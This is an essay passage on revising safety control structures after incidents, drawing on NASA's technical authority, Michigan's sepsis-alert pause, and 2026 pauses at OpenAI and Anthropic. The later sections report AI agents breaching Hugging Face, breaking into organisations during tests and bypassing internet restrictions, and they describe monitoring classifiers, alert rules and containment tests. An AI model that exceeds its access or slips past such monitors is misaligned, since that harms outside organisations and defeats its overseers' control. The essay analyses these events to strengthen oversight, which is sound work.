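In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues also used a model of NASA's organisational culture to analyse the new authority's risks. Both exercises examined the design but could not show whether a warrant holder would refuse a waiver the week before a launch.

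### A second revision

After about a year, NASA began to replace the warrant holders. Michael Griffin, who had become the agency's administrator in 2005, moved technical authority into the existing engineering departments and gave each project its own chief engineer. Senior specialists called Technical Fellows would look after their disciplines across the agency but would have no power to approve or refuse anything.

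Griffin kept the technical authority outside the programme managers' chain of command. Before a flight, the technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety office certified that the programme had complied. The administrator received all three judgements separately.

The new arrangement used people who already knew the work, which probably made reviews faster and better informed. It also gave some of the authority to engineers working on the projects, who were less independent than the warrant holders had been. Leveson's predictions were about gradual decay under pressure, but the warrant system ended because a new leader chose a different design. An organisation that revises its control structure should therefore expect later leaders to revise it again, and should write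 down which features they must keep.

The principle was still in place in 2018, when NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* described technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine as a key part of the agency's checks and balances. The document records an April 2018 meeting at which two NASA councils considered options from a review of these authorities.

### Michigan's sepsis alert

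In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, commercial software that estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis within six hours. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) states that the hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the paper, chaired the committee.

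The letter's explanation is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and fever was no longer associated with bacterial sepsis in the same way. The letter includes no measurements to support this explanation.

The committee seems to have acted mainly on nurses' reports. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh told Piatek that nurses had reported alerts rising to levels that "felt untenable", and that these reports led to the pause. The pause came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

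*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared the model's output in four health systems, including Michigan's, during the three weeks before and the three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
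| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the change. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the second count would have set off an alert, the share would have risen from 9% to about 14% without any extra alerts. But there were also 410 more alerts a day. The model may have wrongly flagged COVID-19 as sepsis, or it may have correctly flagged very ill people. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, so their count confirms what the nurses noticed but not the letter's explanation for it.

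The committee could justify a pause without knowing the cause, because even accurate alerts do harm if nurses have no time to respond to them. The cause matters more in choosing a remedy. The model needs correcting if it misclassifies COVID-19, but if it is accurate and still overwhelms the staff, the remedy is a higher threshold or more nurses.

The accounts also differ on how final the decision was. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, whereas Wong and colleagues write that the hospital paused the alerts. Singh co-wrote both. Neither publication explains what the nurses used instead, what would have justified restarting the alerts, or whether the hospital did so. The two publications document the restriction well but do not show that the hospital revised the whole control structure.

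The letter recommends how hospitals should divide the monitoring. The committee should track each model's accuracy and look for changes in equipment, software, patients and treatment that could affect it. Doctors and nurses should report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and the committee should tell them what it did in response. When a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, the committee could first run it without showing the results to staff.

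A supplier's update does not remove the need for monitoring. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The second version of Epic's model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at separating patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It still produced many false alerts, and its performance varied considerably between institutions.

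### OpenAI's pauses

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its restrictions to its agents' breach of Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It slowed Astra's release on 7 August and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), voluntarily told the White House. Axios suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

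For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scores on tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused work in its research clusters where advanced models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Staff then assessed each piece of work before allowing it to resume. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune (2026) noted, while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

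According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The condition for releasing Astra more widely was vaguer. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would expand access once it was confident the model had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Outsiders could not verify that calibration in the way they could verify that a training environment meets a written requirement.

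The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during a training run. The first set of changes had not blocked every way around the restrictions.

### A new duty to pause

During the June alert described earlier, on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and let it continue. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being raised. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the new default is to pause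 the activity.

Staff therefore no longer need proof of danger before they stop something. The rule may not have changed the decision in June, though, because staff then had an explanation for what they saw. If "it is only a hacking test" still counts as showing that an alert is false, they could clear the same alert again. The rule should require them to establish that the agent stayed within the test's limits before clearing such an alert.

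OpenAI applied this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of its earlier model Sol, and later to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that the system added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing is likely to create pressure to relax the monitoring once the breach is no longer recent.

On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

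卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the duties in these guidelines:

- Another team member writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the team running the training must reply.
- A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
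- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the safety case, staff start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.
- The senior leader of a training run answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

The individual vetoes are an improvement because the head of safety does not have to persuade the others. The automatic pause protects against an overnight alert that nobody answers, but not against one that someone acknowledges and then ignores. Performance reviews could backfire if leaders improve their record by reporting fewer incidents, as the California construction workers did. Judging leaders on whether they investigated problems promptly would be safer.

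OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release. It was monitoring advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses with tools. It had also decided to train them without live internet access and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version.

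The company also tests its containment continuously. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a much better check than a written policy, although it tests the barriers more directly than the people who answer the alerts. The account is OpenAI's own, and it states only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the company's Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. Because this wording makes the steps optional, they are easy to skip when a release is late.

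NASA's predicted failures could all occur at OpenAI too. Requirements for training environments could weaken, exceptions could become routine, and slow reviews could lead researchers to run their work somewhere less secure. The equivalent of NASA's review-time indicator would be how long staff take to clear an alert and the share of alerts they dismiss just before the 30-minute deadline.

### Anthropic and the embedded evaluators

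Anthropic also halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Axios notes that the company had already withdrawn a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran its controls. The decision to pause some work was therefore more clearly at its managers' discretion.

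In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 23 September Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI would let outside organisations assess safety while it trained and developed models.

These pledges become monitoring duties only when somebody fills in the rest of the responsibility table, including who must respond to the evaluators' findings. If evaluators cannot stop a training run themselves, they should be able to take urgent warnings directly to the board and, where the law allows, to a regulator.

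Evaluators working inside a company could watch how staff treat alerts, which the METR and Redwood researchers could not do in six days at OpenAI under their agreed scope. Embedded evaluators could also become less independent as they come to share their hosts' assumptions. Fixed terms, payment from outside the company and a right to publish disagreements would help protect their independence. These are inferences from how other monitors fail, since a pledge is not evidence of how embedded evaluators perform.

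### A revision procedure

The cases suggest seven steps, but the evidence for them is uneven. The later steps have much less support than the early ones.

| Step | NASA | Michigan | OpenAI | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss of Columbia | Nurses' reports of too many alerts | Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities | All three cases |
| Restriction | Grounded the shuttles | AI committee paused the alerts | Paused training and some use of tools | All three cases |
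| Renewed hazard analysis | Analysis of the new authority | None described | Safety documentation before training runs | NASA; OpenAI in part |
| Reassignment | Chief Engineer and warrant holders, then engineering departments | Recommended in the letter | Duty to pause; individual vetoes | NASA and OpenAI |
| Updated records | New policy and procedures | None described | Guidelines, safety cases and dissenting reports | NASA and OpenAI |
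| Test of the new monitors | Design analysed on paper | None described | Models attack the containment | Mostly inference |
| Conditions for lifting the restriction | Separate certifications before flight, under the second revision | None described | New requirements met before restarting the largest run | OpenAI; NASA in part |

Michigan is the clearest example of why restriction should come before analysis. If the committee had waited for Wong and colleagues' count, the nurses would have had the extra alerts throughout the first wave. But a quick restriction also needs a named person to end it.

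Suppose the patient safety nurse in the hypothetical hospital finds five missed patients in a week, against a limit of three. The clinical safety officer rolls back the model the same day and puts the wards on manual observations. She then asks one person to trace the cause, a duty that the original table assigned to nobody. That person discovers that the laboratory has started to report a blood test in different units and the model has been misreading it.

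Correcting the conversion would repair the model but leave the control structure unchanged. The analysts repeat the hazard analysis and find that nobody is responsible for warning the data team before the laboratory changes a test. They assign this duty to the laboratory manager and make the IT manager responsible for checking daily that the model's inputs are within their normal ranges. The hospital updates the table and adds a permanent row for the person who traced the cause.

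The new monitors then need a test. The hospital could put altered results into a copy of the system and see whether the daily check flags them. If the check catches all 29 of 29 varied test faults, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of such faults. A check that caught only 90% would get a perfect score less than once in twenty attempts:

*0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047*

Before she sees these results, the clinical safety officer should write the conditions for bringing the model back. She might require a perfect score on the test faults, a successful practice rollback and four weeks on two wards without exceeding any limit.

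### Before and after without a comparison

Even a well-documented revision may appear to cause an improvement that would have happened anyway. Suppose that the hospital's model misses an average of two patients a week and that the number varies by chance. The number will exceed the limit of three in about one week in seven, even though nothing has changed. The weeks above the limit will average about 4.5 missed patients, and the weeks that follow them will average two. If the hospital revises a duty after every week above the limit, the number of missed patients will appear to fall by more than half on average, even if the revisions have no effect.

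Rare accidents create a different problem. The shuttles had flown 113 missions and lost two by 2003. They flew 22 more before NASA retired them in 2011 and lost none. If the risk per flight had stayed exactly as before, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about two in three:

*(111 ÷ 113)²² ≈ 0.68*

NASA also changed other procedures and the shuttle's fuel tank after the accident, so no one could tell how much the technical authority contributed, even from a much longer record of safe flights.

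At OpenAI, better monitoring may increase recorded violations even when actual violations fall. Suppose agents break the rules 100 times a month and monitors catch half, so the company records 50 violations. If a revision reduces violations to 70 and monitors now catch 90%, the company will record 63. Anyone who judges the revision by recorded violations will conclude that it failed. Planting test faults at a steady rate would help, because the company could measure changes in the monitors' detection rate separately.

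A comparison group would deal with most of these difficulties. The hospital could choose half its wards at random, introduce the revised duties there first and compare both halves over the same weeks. If each half started with one missed patient a week and the revision halved that number, the hospital would need about 46 weeks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could introduce a new alert procedure in some research clusters before others and plant the same test faults in each, which should give an answer much sooner.
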